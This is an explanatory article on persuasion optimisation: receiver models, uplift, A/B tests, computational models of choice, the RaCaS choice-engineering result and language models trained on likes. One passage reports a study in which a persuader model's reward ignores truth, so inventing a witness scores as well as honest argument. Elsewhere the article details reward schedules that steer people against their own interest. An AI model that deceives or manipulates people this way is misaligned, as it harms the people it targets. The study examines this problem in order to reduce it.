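# Persuasion optimisation: predicting and steering human behaviour with computational models of motivation and communication

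## What persuasion optimisation is and the steps it consists of

Persuasion optimisation means choosing or writing messages by their predicted or measured effect on a target metric, which is a quantity the sender wants to raise. A shop's target metric may be clicks or purchases, a charity's may be donations, and a campaign's may be votes. The sender builds a receiver model, which is any model that predicts a response from a message and some facts about the person or audience receiving it. The sender compares messages with the model, sends the most promising one, and corrects the model using the actual response.

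Advertisers did parts of this by hand a century ago. Today the receiver model can be a language model, a program that has learned to write by predicting what comes next in very large amounts of text. A similar program can draft the messages. The definition doesn't require messages to be honest or to contain an argument, so it covers both a text message reminding students to file a form and manipulation, which is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement.

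### Lasswell's question and Weaver's three levels

Harold Lasswell, an American scholar of political communication, proposed in a 1948 essay, available in Schramm's *Mass Communications* (1960), that an act of communication can be described by answering five questions: who is speaking, what they say, through which channel, to whom, and with what effect. In persuasion optimisation, the answers to the first four are inputs and the effect is the output. The sender is usually fixed, while the wording, channel and audience can be changed.

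Wording alone can strongly affect whether people agree to a request. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2024) describes a 1978 field experiment in which 60% of people agreed to a bare request to use the photocopier, and 93% agreed when the request ended "because I need to make copies".

Lasswell also wrote that audiences "talk back" after a delay, and that many controllers of mass media were already using scientific sampling to hear from them sooner.

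A year later the mathematician Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, divided communication into problems at three levels:

- the technical problem: how accurately can symbols travel from sender to receiver?
- the semantic problem: how precisely do those symbols convey the intended meaning?
- the effectiveness problem: how effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?

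Weaver was introducing the work of Claude Shannon, whose mathematics applied directly only to the technical problem. A phone line can carry a charity's appeal clearly, and the listener can understand every word but still hang up. Persuasion optimisation addresses the effectiveness problem. Researchers at Adobe still considered this problem largely unsolved when they trained their "large content and behaviour models" on messages together with people's responses (Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content*).

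Weaver cautioned that "success" and "desired" have no useful meaning without value judgements. Whoever chooses the target metric makes that judgement, and it is easy to choose badly. People may like a message without changing their opinion, an objection that *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* raises to earlier studies that relied on favourable ratings. Attitude outcomes (what people say they think after a message) also differ from behavioural outcomes (what they do, such as signing or donating), so a sender who optimises for one may not get the other.

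### The loop

Take a charity that writes to its past supporters. The full cycle runs like this:

1. Collect data: who received which letter, when, and whether they gave.
2. Build a receiver model from those records.
3. Predict the effect of each candidate letter on each kind of supporter, including letters the charity has never sent.
4. Choose the best candidate, or write a new one with the model's predictions as a guide.
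5. Deliver it.
6. Measure what the recipients do, and what similar people do who got a different letter or none.
7. Update the model and start again.

Real senders often skip steps. A campaign with money for testing can skip the receiver model and try ten advertisements on a sample of voters. A sender with no time to test can rely on the model's predictions without checking them, which costs less but is much riskier.

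Language models can serve as receiver models in steps 2 and 3 and as writers in step 4. The sender usually steers them with a prompt, a written instruction that the model reads before it answers, but prompts control the output only loosely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 tried to persuade people in typed conversation. In one condition, the researchers wanted the AI messages to be as short as those of elite human debaters, about 51 words, but some models wrote too much and others too little. Each day the researchers therefore calculated every model's average so far and reset the word target in its prompt, to bring the final average to the debaters' figure. This procedure is a small-scale example of steps 4 to 7, with message length as the metric.

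### What the sender maximises

The choice in step 4 has a compact form:

$$m^* = \arg\max_m \; \big( E[Y \mid m, x, c] - k(m) \big)$$

Here m is a message, x is what the sender knows about the person, and c is the context, such as the channel and the time of day. Y is the target metric, and E is its expected (average) value. k(m) is the cost of making and sending the message, in the same unit as Y. The best message, m*, has the highest expected Y after subtracting k(m).

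The candidates should include "send nothing", at a cost of zero. Otherwise the formula would pick the least bad letter for a person whom every letter annoys. The same rule appears in the marketing literature: *Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) advises targeting only people for whom the predicted effect is positive, then accounting for costs. The best policy is often to write to only part of the list, but a test that compares writing to everybody with writing to nobody does not evaluate that option.

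The expectation is the average value Y would have if the sender sent m to people like this one. This can be quite different from the average among people who received m in the past. If the charity posted its glossiest letter only to its richest supporters, that letter will look more effective in the records than it is.

### Outcomes and effects

Suppose 10% of a group of a charity's supporters donate when they get no message, and 14% donate when they get message A. The treatment effect of A, the difference between what people do after getting it and what the same people would have done without it, is 4 percentage points (pp). When similar people get message B, 12% donate, so its effect is 2 pp. Message C goes to the charity's most loyal donors. Of these, 30% donate, but 29% would have donated anyway, so its effect is 1 pp.

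Now let a letter cost 50p and an average gift be £20, and send 1,000 copies each of A and C.

| | Message A | Message C |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients who give | 140 | 300 |
| Would have given anyway | 100 | 290 |
| Extra gifts | 40 | 10 |
| Extra income | £800 | £200 |
| Postage and printing | £500 | £500 |
| Net result | £300 gain | £300 loss |

C's response rate is more than twice A's, but C loses money. Even an accurate model of who will donate would put the loyal donors at the top of the mailing list. Marketers have long complained about the same problem. *Boosting algorithms for uplift modeling* (2018) points out that some customers would have bought without the campaign, so the money spent on reaching them is wasted.

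For one person in one situation, the message with the best expected outcome is also the message with the largest effect, because the person's chance of giving without a letter is the same whichever message is sent. The distinction between outcome and effect matters when senders decide whom to write to or compare messages that went to different people, and they routinely do both.

In symbols, write Y(1) for what a person does after receiving the message and Y(0) for what the same person does without it. The average effect among people with characteristics x is

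$$\tau(x) = E[\,Y(1) - Y(0) \mid X = x\,]$$

Marketers call this quantity uplift. Nobody can observe it for an individual, because one person cannot both get the message and not get it (*Learning to rank for uplift modeling*, 2020).

A randomised experiment gets around this problem by comparing groups. Chance alone decides who receives the message, so the two groups are alike on average in everything else, and any difference in their behaviour beyond random noise is due to the message. An A/B test is a randomised experiment that compares two versions of something, typically a web page, an app or an email, on a metric such as the click rate. *Bias Variance Tradeoff in Analysis of Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes such tests as fast becoming the gold standard for judging changes to websites and apps. An A/B test of the charity's first two letters would show A ahead of B by 2 pp,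 but it would not show whether either letter works better than no letter unless a third group received nothing.

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) shows how much this matters outside a made-up charity. It analyses two yearly experiments, with over 53,000 students in total, in which texts and emails reminded community college students in New York to renew their applications for financial aid. In 2017, the reminders increased the share of students who filed by the priority deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from a base of 37%.

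If the college in this study could have reminded only half the students, choosing them at random would have kept half the gain, while choosing those with the highest predicted effect would have kept about 68% of it. Choosing the students least likely to file would have kept less than a third, though many administrators would pick them because they seem to need the reminder most. The reminders worked best on students with middling or high chances of filing, who needed only a little encouragement. Students who had already dropped out responded less.

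Outcome predictions are still useful for choosing whom to target. *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* (2021) collects cases in which targeting by predicted outcome works as well as targeting by predicted effect, or better. Effects are small and hard to estimate, while outcomes are easier to predict and sometimes rise and fall with the effects. In Athey and colleagues' data, the most flexible estimate of individual effects was noisy, and a simple formula based on each student's predicted chance of filing did better, keeping around 75% of the gain with half the reminders. But this approach requires knowing whether effects rise or fall with the predicted outcome, and here an experiment showed that the intuitive guess was backwards.

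### From intuition to tests to learned models

In *Scientific Advertising*, the advertising writer Claude Hopkins (1923) thought advertisers no longer had to guess which advertisements worked. He described agencies that put a coded coupon in each advertisement and counted how many were returned. For one five-dollar article, replies to the first advertisement cost 85 cents each. Another man wrote an advertisement he thought was better, but its replies cost $14.20 each. Replies to a third averaged 41 cents each for two years. Because some replies were worthless, Hopkins ultimately judged advertisements by cost per customer.

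This was real measurement, but it only compared advertisements with one another. Every group saw an advertisement, so the coupons could not show who would have bought without one. Hopkins also expected the tests to establish permanent laws of selling.

The web made testing fast and nearly free. Google's engineers ran their first A/B test in 2000 to decide how many search results to show per page, according to The Conversation. Dan Siroker, a product manager, later taught the method to staff on Barack Obama's presidential campaign (Fortune, 2015). Large technology companies now run hundreds of experiments at once, each on millions of users. The marginal cost of another experiment is close to zero, according to ExP Platform, a site that collects research on online experiments.

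Message testing suggests that intuition is a poor guide to what persuades. Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment, then asked 1,524 political practitioners and over 21,000 laypeople to predict them. Both groups did barely better than chance, and long experience did not help. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners forecast the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, and the forecasts did track the results, although every group overestimated the effects. Because this second study tested far fewer messages and covered only one subject, it is weaker evidence, and a sender choosing among political messages should not rely much on experts' predictions.

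Research on political advertising has not found Hopkins's permanent laws either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran in 2018 and 2020, covering 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement moved voting intentions by 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points, depending on the year and the type of race. Respondents answered straight after viewing, and Hewitt and colleagues expect much smaller effects in the field.

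Advertisements were often 50% more or less persuasive than average, so campaigns could gain by choosing the right ones. But the usual theories, such as that attacks or new facts work better, explained very little of the variation, and features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020. In simulations, a campaign does best by spending over a tenth of its media budget on experiments. Several of the researchers work for Swayable, the company that sold the tests, which is a reason for caution about that figure, though the archive of tests is complete and the campaigns could not hide their failures.

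If theory can't predict which message will work best, a sender can test every candidate or train a model on past results to find patterns that no theory describes. The data can also come from outside planned experiments. Singh and colleagues, for example, paired similar posts by the same company that received very different numbers of likes.

The newest work takes people out of the loop during training. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, train one language model, the sender, to prosecute historical criminal cases before another, the receiver, which plays a juror and reports its belief in conviction as a number between 0 and 1. Apart from a small bonus for correct formatting, the sender's basic reward is the belief shift

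$$J = \mu_T - \mu_0$$

where μ₀ is the juror's belief at the start and μ_T the belief after the last of T rounds. A juror who moves from 0.1 to 0.6 earns the sender 0.5. With human jurors a before-and-after score like this would also pick up any change of mind that would have happened without the prosecutor, and a control group would have to take it out.

J has no term for cost or truth, so a sender who invents a witness scores as well as one who reads out the evidence, if both raise belief by the same amount. Wei and colleagues therefore define aligned persuasion as raising J as far as possible while keeping a separate score, based on which persuasion strategies the sender used, above a set minimum.

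## Models of motivation and choice

A receiver model can be just a record of who did what after which message. Psychologists and economists have also tried to express what people want as numbers and derive their behaviour from those numbers. Such a model can work with less data, and it can predict how people will respond to offers that nobody has made yet.

### Wants as numbers

The psychologist Cushman, in *Computational Social Psychology*, separates reward from value. Reward is a number attached to a state of affairs that someone wants for its own sake. Value belongs to an action, and is the reward the person can expect from it in the long run. If an action a can lead to various outcomes s, its value is

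$$Q(a) = \sum_s R(s)\, p(s \mid a)$$

Suppose a charity's supporter values a new village well at 10 and thinks there is a 30% chance that a gift will be what gets it built. Giving then has an expected value of 3, which the charity can raise by making the well seem more valuable or the gift seem more likely to get it built. The rewards don't have to be selfish. Cushman describes experiments in which people pay for fairness or revenge, anonymously and with no chance of getting the money back.

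People seldom know the probabilities, so they learn values from experience. The usual learning rule, the simplest form of what computer scientists call Q-learning, is

$$Q \leftarrow Q + a\,(r - Q)$$

Here r is the reward the person has just received, and a is the learning rate, which lies between 0 and 1. The term in brackets measures surprise, so a reward that matches expectations does not change the estimate.

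Choice is noisy, and people sometimes take the option they value less. For two options A and B, the standard choice rule is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-b\,(Q_A - Q_B))}$$

At b = 0 the person tosses a coin, and at a high b they nearly always take the better option.

If a = 0.2, b = 3 and both values start at 0, the person initially picks A half the time. A reward of 1 for choosing A raises its value to 0.2 and P(A) to about 0.65. A second reward adds only 0.16 to the value, because it is less surprising, and raises P(A) to about 0.75. If the next choice of A earns nothing, P(A) falls to about 0.70.

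Neither rule mentions waiting or trouble. Modellers usually handle delay with a discount. In the hyperbolic form, a reward R that arrives after D days is worth

$$V = \frac{R}{1 + kD}$$

today, where k measures impatience. With k = 0.02, £15 in 30 days is worth about £9.40, so the person prefers £10 now. Push both payments back by 60 days and the preference flips, because the £10 is now worth £4.55 and the £15 is worth £5.36. (Exponential discounting, the economists' traditional choice, never produces such a flip.) Costs shrink with distance too, which is a reason for a charity to ask today for a monthly gift that starts in the spring.

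Models of choice usually subtract the effort an action requires from its value. When a charity fills in a form in advance, it reduces that effort without changing what anyone thinks of the charity.

### From motives to behaviour and back

Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, use "forward model" for anything that uses a person's beliefs, goals and desires to predict what they will do. An inverse model infers a person's motives from their actions.

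How much psychology a forward model needs depends on how much data there is. Ho and Griffiths describe a 2015 contest in which entrants learned how often people had chosen each gamble in 90 pairs, then predicted the choices in new pairs. Models by psychologists and economists tended to beat off-the-shelf machine learning. In a later contest with 210 pairs, fairly generic machine learning did better. With over 10,000 pairs, an unconstrained neural network beat every existing theory, though a mixture of the classic theories matched it with much less data. Theory would probably help a charity with a few hundred past responses more than a platform with billions.

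Inverse models typically rely on Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions}) \propto P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal})\, P(\text{goal})$$

The first factor on the right side of the formula is a forward model. Cushman credits this approach to Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, who in 2009 showed people a figure walking around obstacles and asked where it was heading. The formula predicted people's guesses well.

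A charity could use the same calculation. If it thinks a supporter is equally likely to care about recognition or impact, it could offer a choice between a name on a donor wall and a sponsor's matching gift. With b = 3 and a value gap of 0.5 in favour of the option that suits the motive, a recognition-seeker picks the wall 82% of the time and an impact-seeker 18%. If the supporter picks the wall, the probability that they are motivated by recognition rises from 50% to 82%. A second such choice raises it to 95%, and the charity can then open its next letter with the list of donors instead of the number of wells it has funded.

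That 95% is reliable only if the list of motives includes the one behind this supporter's choices. If the supporter ticks whichever box comes first, and the wall was listed first both times, the charity has learned nothing about whether they want recognition.

Ho and Griffiths describe communication as action aimed at changing the receiver's mental state or future actions. Receivers also reason about that aim when they interpret a message. For example, a supporter will take a compliment differently if they read it as the start of a request for money.

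### The choice engineering competition

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) announced a contest to find out whether quantitative models help with changing people's choices, which is harder than predicting them. "Choice architecture" is the economist Richard Thaler's term for nudging people with qualitative psychological principles. Dan and Loewenstein used "choice engineering" for nudging people with quantitative models.

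Each participant chose 100 times between two options on a screen. After each choice, they learned whether it had earned a one-cent reward, but not what the other option would have paid. The entrants decided which trials would carry rewards and tried to make participants choose a target option as often as possible. Each option had to carry a reward on exactly 25 trials, so neither was better overall. In the static track, entrants fixed the whole schedule in advance, choosing from about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possibilities. In the dynamic track, they wrote a program that set the next trial's rewards based on the participant's choices so far.

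Dan and Loewenstein first tested reward schedules on a simulated chooser that followed Q-learning. A rule of thumb (put the target's rewards first and the other option's last) led it to choose the target 55% of the time. A static schedule optimised for Q-learning raised this to 64%, and a dynamic one to 70%. Static and dynamic schedules optimised for CATIE, a different model of choice, produced only 53% and 52%, so a sender who optimises with the wrong model of the receiver can do worse than one who uses a rule of thumb.

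The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Reports differ on which entry won. *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, a Neuroscience News article that carries the Hebrew University's press release, names a schedule based on CATIE as the winner. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) report in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* that their own entry, RaCaS, came first.

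| Entry | Track | Target choices |
|---|---|---|
| RaCaS, first version | Dynamic | 70.4% |
| RaCaS, second version | Dynamic | 69.2% |
| Best static schedule | Static | about 65% |
| RaCaS team's best static schedule | Static | about 64% |

RaCaS had the highest score of any entry in either track. The Choice Engineering Competition rules provide for a separate winner in each track, so the CATIE schedule probably won the static track. The organisers' article, *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025), concludes that choice engineering was the most successful method. That could be true of the static track, but it doesn't fit the competition as a whole, because the RaCaS team started from a qualitative hunch about people.

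Even among static schedules, the models' lead over intuition was small. *Behind RaCaS*, the team's own account, describes a static schedule built on intuitive principles whose performance did not differ significantly from that of the track's winner. However, RaCaS's lead over the CATIE schedule does not clearly show that psychology outperforms models, because RaCaS could react to each person and a static schedule could not.

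RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick") was based on a hunch that people enjoy predictable patterns. The algorithm first rewarded every second click on the target option, then every third, fourth and fifth. If the person tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they came back. The algorithm placed the other option's rewards on trials when the person was due a reward on the target, or saved them for the end, so people who explored mostly found nothing.

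This cost the participants money. They were trying to earn as much as possible, but under RaCaS they collected about 25 of the 50 rewards, as many as random clicking would earn. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28 rewards, and the rest averaged 24.6.

### How CATIE differs from Q-learning

Q-learning summarises a person's whole history with an option in one number. In Ori Plonsky and Ido Erev's CATIE model (contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration), people recall what followed similar runs of outcomes, follow trends, repeat their last choice and occasionally experiment.

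The two models make different predictions about what happens after a rare event. In Q-learning, a surprising payoff has its greatest influence on the very next choice. With a = 0.2, each later outcome shrinks that influence by a fifth, so less than 9% of it remains after eleven more outcomes. People react differently. In experiments described in *Humans as intuitive classifiers*, people chose between a guaranteed payoff of zero and a gamble with a rare, extreme outcome, and their reaction to the rare outcome was weakest three trials later and strongest 11 to 16 trials later. A model that searches memory for similar runs can reproduce this delay, because the moments just after a rare outcome resemble earlier moments when nothing unusual followed.

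CATIE is one possible explanation of the wave, but *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching* points out that the wave could also arise if people choose each option about as often as they expect it to come up. The delay is therefore better evidence against plain Q-learning than for CATIE.

### Centaur, a general model of choice

CATIE and Q-learning each cover a narrow family of tasks. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a single model intended for all such tasks. The team built it by further training Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with 60,092 participants and over 10 million choices.

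Binz and colleagues scored each model by the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person made, so lower scores are better. On participants left out of its training data, Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.56 for the specialised psychological models and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 64%, against 57% for the specialised models. Centaur had the best score in all but one experiment. It also beat a specialised model when the researchers changed a task's story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they gave people three options in a task that had only two in Centaur's training data.

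Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting a person's next choice from their history is much easier than generating a realistic sequence of choices from scratch. They use a task in which the better of two options becomes the worse one halfway through. A model that always repeats the last choice predicts most trials correctly, but it never switches when it has to generate the choices itself. Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It switched only weakly, and in some runs it kept choosing the worse option to the end.

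Binz and colleagues had also run Centaur on its own in the horizon task, which varies how many choices people have left. It earned about as much as people did (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce the task's best-known result, that people explore more when they have more choices left. Their switching test has a weakness, because it compared Centaur's behaviour with that of a simulated learner rather than people.

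Persuaders should take this criticism seriously, because choosing a message requires predicting what people would do in circumstances that haven't happened yet. A model that relies on what they did last time can't help much with that.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the task instructions with an instruction to answer "J" every time. Centaur should have done so, and therefore predicted human choices badly, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks tested. When they deleted everything except the past choices, it still beat them on two. It did best with the full text, so it was making some use of the words. Xie and Zhu raised a similar concern in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. For persuasion this is worse than the switching problem, because the message is text, and a receiver model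 that can predict choices without the text cannot rank messages.

Other critics object to Centaur as science. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has none of the basic limits of human minds and that predicting behaviour doesn't explain it. Bowers, one of these critics, and his colleagues tested Centaur and found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) argues that Centaur's 160 tasks were really one task, finishing a story about somebody in an experiment.

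These criticisms have partial answers. Liu and Ding don't think their results invalidate the general approach. On the lack of a theory, *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) describes later work in which Binz and colleagues used Centaur as a benchmark to refine a readable model of one task until it predicted almost as well. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories found in Centaur's simulated data can hold for real people. But its task was close to Centaur's training data, each choice was independent of the last, and nobody received feedback. The study recommends using human participants for tasks further from the training data.

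Models like this are also getting smaller. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026), a model less than a hundredth of Centaur's size tied with it on one choice task that neither had trained on, and came close on another (0.54 against 0.51). A small charity could run such a model, but would still need to check that its predictions change with the wording of a letter.

### What theories in words add

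Campaigners more often work with theories that have no equations. In Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, people's intentions depend on their attitude to an action, what they think others expect of them, and whether they feel able to do it. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed two routes to persuasion. People who are motivated and able to think about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, while others rely on cues such as the speaker's fame.

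Both theories cover factors that a learning rule leaves out. Someone who has never given blood has no history of rewards from it, but may have a clear idea of whether friends would approve. And if there are two routes to persuasion, a careful argument won't persuade a reader who only glances at the page.

The trouble starts when someone tries to compute with them. Planned behaviour looks easy enough, with intention as a weighted sum:

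$$I = w_1 A + w_2 N + w_3 C$$

where A is attitude, N the perceived expectations of others and C the feeling of control. But the weights differ between behaviours and audiences, so the sender has to estimate them afresh, and nothing in the formula turns a sentence into a change in A. The two-route theory has a harder problem. If a "strong" argument just means one that persuades attentive readers, the theory can't tell a sender in advance which argument to use.

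Cushman similarly complains that readers understand words such as "automatic" and "intuitive" in different ways, whereas numbers and functions have agreed meanings. But Cushman also notes that psychologists rarely take their models' exact predictions seriously.

A formal model of choice can change practical advice. People tend to pick unhealthy snacks when they are in a hurry. Cushman describes a model that produces this pattern with a single process, in which evidence for each option builds up until one is far enough ahead. Information about taste arrives sooner than information about health, so quick choices favour taste. The popular explanation instead involves two competing systems, one fast and impulsive and the other slow and sensible. If the single-process model is right, a health campaign should make nutritional facts quicker to see instead of urging people to resist temptation.

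### From buttons to messages

Most of this evidence comes from people pressing buttons for small rewards, and the parts of the theory don't all carry over equally well.

The choice rule predicts that reminders do little for people who are very unlikely to act. With b = 3, a message that adds 0.1 to an action's value raises a 50% chance of acting to 57%, but raises a 5% chance to less than 7%. The financial-aid reminders in New York roughly fit this prediction, since they worked best on students with moderate or high chances of filing. The fit is loose because the rule also predicts small gains among people who are almost certain to act. Any other S-shaped curve would fit the results equally well.

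The learning rule is harder to transfer. RaCaS had 100 trials with instant feedback. A charity that writes to its donors four times a year would need 25 years to reach 100 trials, and donors rarely see what their gifts achieved.

In the laboratory, experimenters also tell people what their options are. Someone who receives a charity's letter could do many other things with £20, most of which never cross their mind. Cushman cites consumer research in which the options that come to mind explain at least as much of the final choice as how people then weigh them. A message can therefore work just by making people think of giving to the charity, and the two-option rule has no term for this.

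The effects also differ greatly in size. RaCaS moved choices by 1.16 standard deviations. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues contrast this with a meta-analysis of nudges that found an average effect of 0.04 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour successful results. They accept that their result may shrink outside the laboratory, and it very likely would, because the algorithm controlled every reward a participant could get, while a letter-writer controls only what the letter says.

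Some senders do have that kind of control. An app that sends ten notifications a day and decides what follows each tap runs 100 trials in ten days. A streak that resets when the user misses a day uses much the same carrot and stick as RaCaS.

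## Models that learn message response from past behaviour

A sender can train a receiver model on old messages and people's reactions to them, so that it learns which features of a message go with which reactions. A charity could use such a model to decide whether to open its next letter with a question or a photograph, which a learning rule can't determine. This approach requires a great many records but no theory of motivation.

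Large platforms have the most data on past behaviour. *GenPage* (2026) describes how Netflix turns each viewer's history into tokens, the small units that a language model reads. The tokens for each action record what the viewer did, with which title, when and for how long. Pressing play or giving a thumbs-up counts as an explicit signal, and watching a trailer as an implicit one. YouTube's established model of its users trains on roughly a billion examples a day, according to *TokenMinds* (2026).

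Models like these help a sender choose among existing videos, but writing something new requires a model that also takes the content as input. Researchers can train such models on what people say about themselves. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) does this with questionnaires, personal writing and social science experiments. The models below learn from clicks, likes and replays instead.

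### Reactions as text

Khandelwal and colleagues noticed that language models usually learn from messages with the reactions stripped out. The Enron archive, a collection of 600,000 company emails that often serves as training data, shows how people write emails but not how long the recipients kept them open. The Adobe team's solution was to write the reactions into the training text. For a YouTube video, it works like this:

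1. Divide the video into scenes, transcribe the speech and describe the pictures in words.
2. Add the sender and channel: whose YouTube account it is, how many subscribers it has, and the video's title and date.
3. Add the reactions: a replay score from 0 to 100 for each scene, the number of views, and likes as a percentage of views.
4. Hide some of the reactions and train the model to fill them in.
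5. In other examples, hide some of the speech, leave the reactions visible and train the model to supply the missing words.

The audience for a video or tweet is whoever follows the account. Entries for Adobe's marketing emails could be more detailed. One could state that an email about PDF software went to experienced users in the United States on certain dates, and leave the click rate blank.

In step 4, the model learns the probability of a reaction B given the content C, one token at a time:

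$$p(B \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(b_i \mid C, b_1, \dots, b_{i-1})$$

The model predicts a like rate of 2.3% the same way it would finish a sentence. Step 5 reverses this, so a sender can specify a high number of likes and ask for a matching tweet.

The data covered over 40,000 videos and 168 million tweets from about 10,000 company accounts. The model had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), less than a tenth as many as GPT-3.5. In 2023, the team compared it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given at most a few examples in the prompt.

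| Task | Adobe's model | Best GPT model tested | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay scores of a few hidden scenes, within 5 points | 64.8% | 38.1% | 10% |
| Replay scores when all are hidden, within 5 points | 17.2% | 14.3% | 10% |
| High or low likes, for tweets later than the training data | 76.9% | 58.8% | 50% |
| Missing speech, from 25 options | 48.7% | 35.0% | 4% |
| Topic of an advertisement | 42.2% | 51.6% | 2.6% |

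The second row is less encouraging. The model did well when given the replay scores of neighbouring scenes, but it barely outperformed GPT-4 when given only the content. Before a video is released, the sender has no replay scores to give the model.

Evidence that one kind of reaction helps predict another is mixed. A model trained on YouTube data and 1,000 email entries predicted clicks on new emails slightly better than one trained on 350,000 email entries alone. Adding YouTube data to the Twitter training raised accuracy on later tweets from 74.3% to 76.9%, but lowered it on unfamiliar brands from 97.7% to 92.2%. On an outside test of predicting how much people like videos, GPT-3.5, with no special training, made much smaller errors than Adobe's model.

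### Transsuasion

Singh and colleagues, an overlapping team, focused on wording and coined "transsuasion" for rewriting a message to get a stronger reaction while the sender, audience, time and channel stay the same. Ideally, the training data would come from experiments that send two wordings to similar people. Tweets are a rough substitute, because companies often post nearly the same thing twice.

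The team collected 180 million company tweets and removed replies, tweets from before 2015, very short tweets and those with fewer than four likes. They then formed 1.57 million pairs of tweets posted by the same account within 45 days of each other, with similar meanings but very different numbers of likes. In some pairs only the text differed, while in others the more popular tweet added a picture or highlighted another part of the same web page.

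They trained a 13-billion-parameter model to predict a tweet's likes, write tweets for a given number of likes, pick which of two tweets got more likes, and rewrite the less-liked tweet as the more-liked one. It picked the more-liked tweet in 77% to 81% of test pairs, depending on whether the accounts or dates were new to it. GPT-4o, given ten examples, scored 60% to 62%. A version of the model that had never trained on pairs scored 76% to 78%, so training on pairs added little to this skill.

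Some of the model's knowledge also came from the original language model. A model trained with all the winners and losers swapped still picked the true winner 38% of the time. The figure would have been about 20% if it had learned only the reversed pattern.

The rewriting results are harder to interpret, because nobody posted the rewrites. Another 13-billion-parameter model acted as judge, after training on the likes of both the training and the test tweets. The team turned its verdicts into Elo ratings, the system used in chess:

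- Original tweets with many likes: 1357
- Best small model, after three rounds of rewriting: 1304
- GPT-4o: 1251
- Original tweets with few likes: 979

A 53-point lead in the ratings means winning about 58% of contests. The judge assessed only 81% to 82% of real pairs correctly, even though it had trained on the test tweets. It had also learned from much the same data as the small model, and probably shared some of that model's mistakes. The ratings show that a small model can write tweets that resemble popular ones, but they are weak evidence that real followers would like the rewrites more.

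Outside Twitter, the small model roughly matched larger ones. Its predictions of people's opinions after they read an AI-written argument had a rank correlation of 0.47 with their actual answers, compared with 0.51 for GPT-4o. It ranked a company's blog posts by number of views about as well as GPT-4 did.

### What a like measures

The number of likes a post gets is the number of people who saw it multiplied by the share of them who liked it. Suppose 10,000 people see one tweet and 1% like it, while 2,000 see another and 2% like it. The first gets 100 likes and the second gets 40. In Transsuasion data, the first would count as the better message, although people who saw the second were twice as likely to like it.

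A like is also a poor guide to persuasion, because most people who follow a software company's account probably use the software already. A lack of response is ambiguous too. *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation* (2026) notes that people interested in a product may still ignore an advertisement for it because they have learned to look past banners.

### Confounding

A model trained on past reactions can favour the wrong messages even if the sender wants only likes. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) distinguishes texts that are correlated with good outcomes from texts that cause them. The two differ when there is a confounder, meaning something that influences both the message and the reaction. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) gives the example of holiday listings. Those with "affordable" in the title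 may get more bookings because they are cheap, and a model trained on these records might advertise a luxury villa as affordable.

On social media, the confounders include the time of posting, who is online, and the platform's ranking system, which affects how many people see a post. Singh and colleagues checked for an effect of time and found almost no correlation (−0.006) between the number of days separating two paired tweets and the difference in their likes, so they made no correction for it. This makes a steady drift over the 45 days unlikely, but it doesn't rule out effects from the hour of posting, a news event or the ranking system.

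The messages in a pair can also differ in meaning. In one published example, a university suggests things to do after final exams, and the more popular version recommends hot springs for the winter break. That version may have been more popular because students like hot springs, not because of its wording.

Loghmani tested how easily a model picks up a false cause, using answers from Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site. Answers posted on Mondays scored higher than those posted on Fridays, apparently because more people were on the site. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained two models. The model trained to imitate the answers used the word "happy" in 13.7% of its own, about the same share as in the data. The model trained to favour the higher-scoring of two answers used it in 21.2%, although the greeting had not raised the scores.

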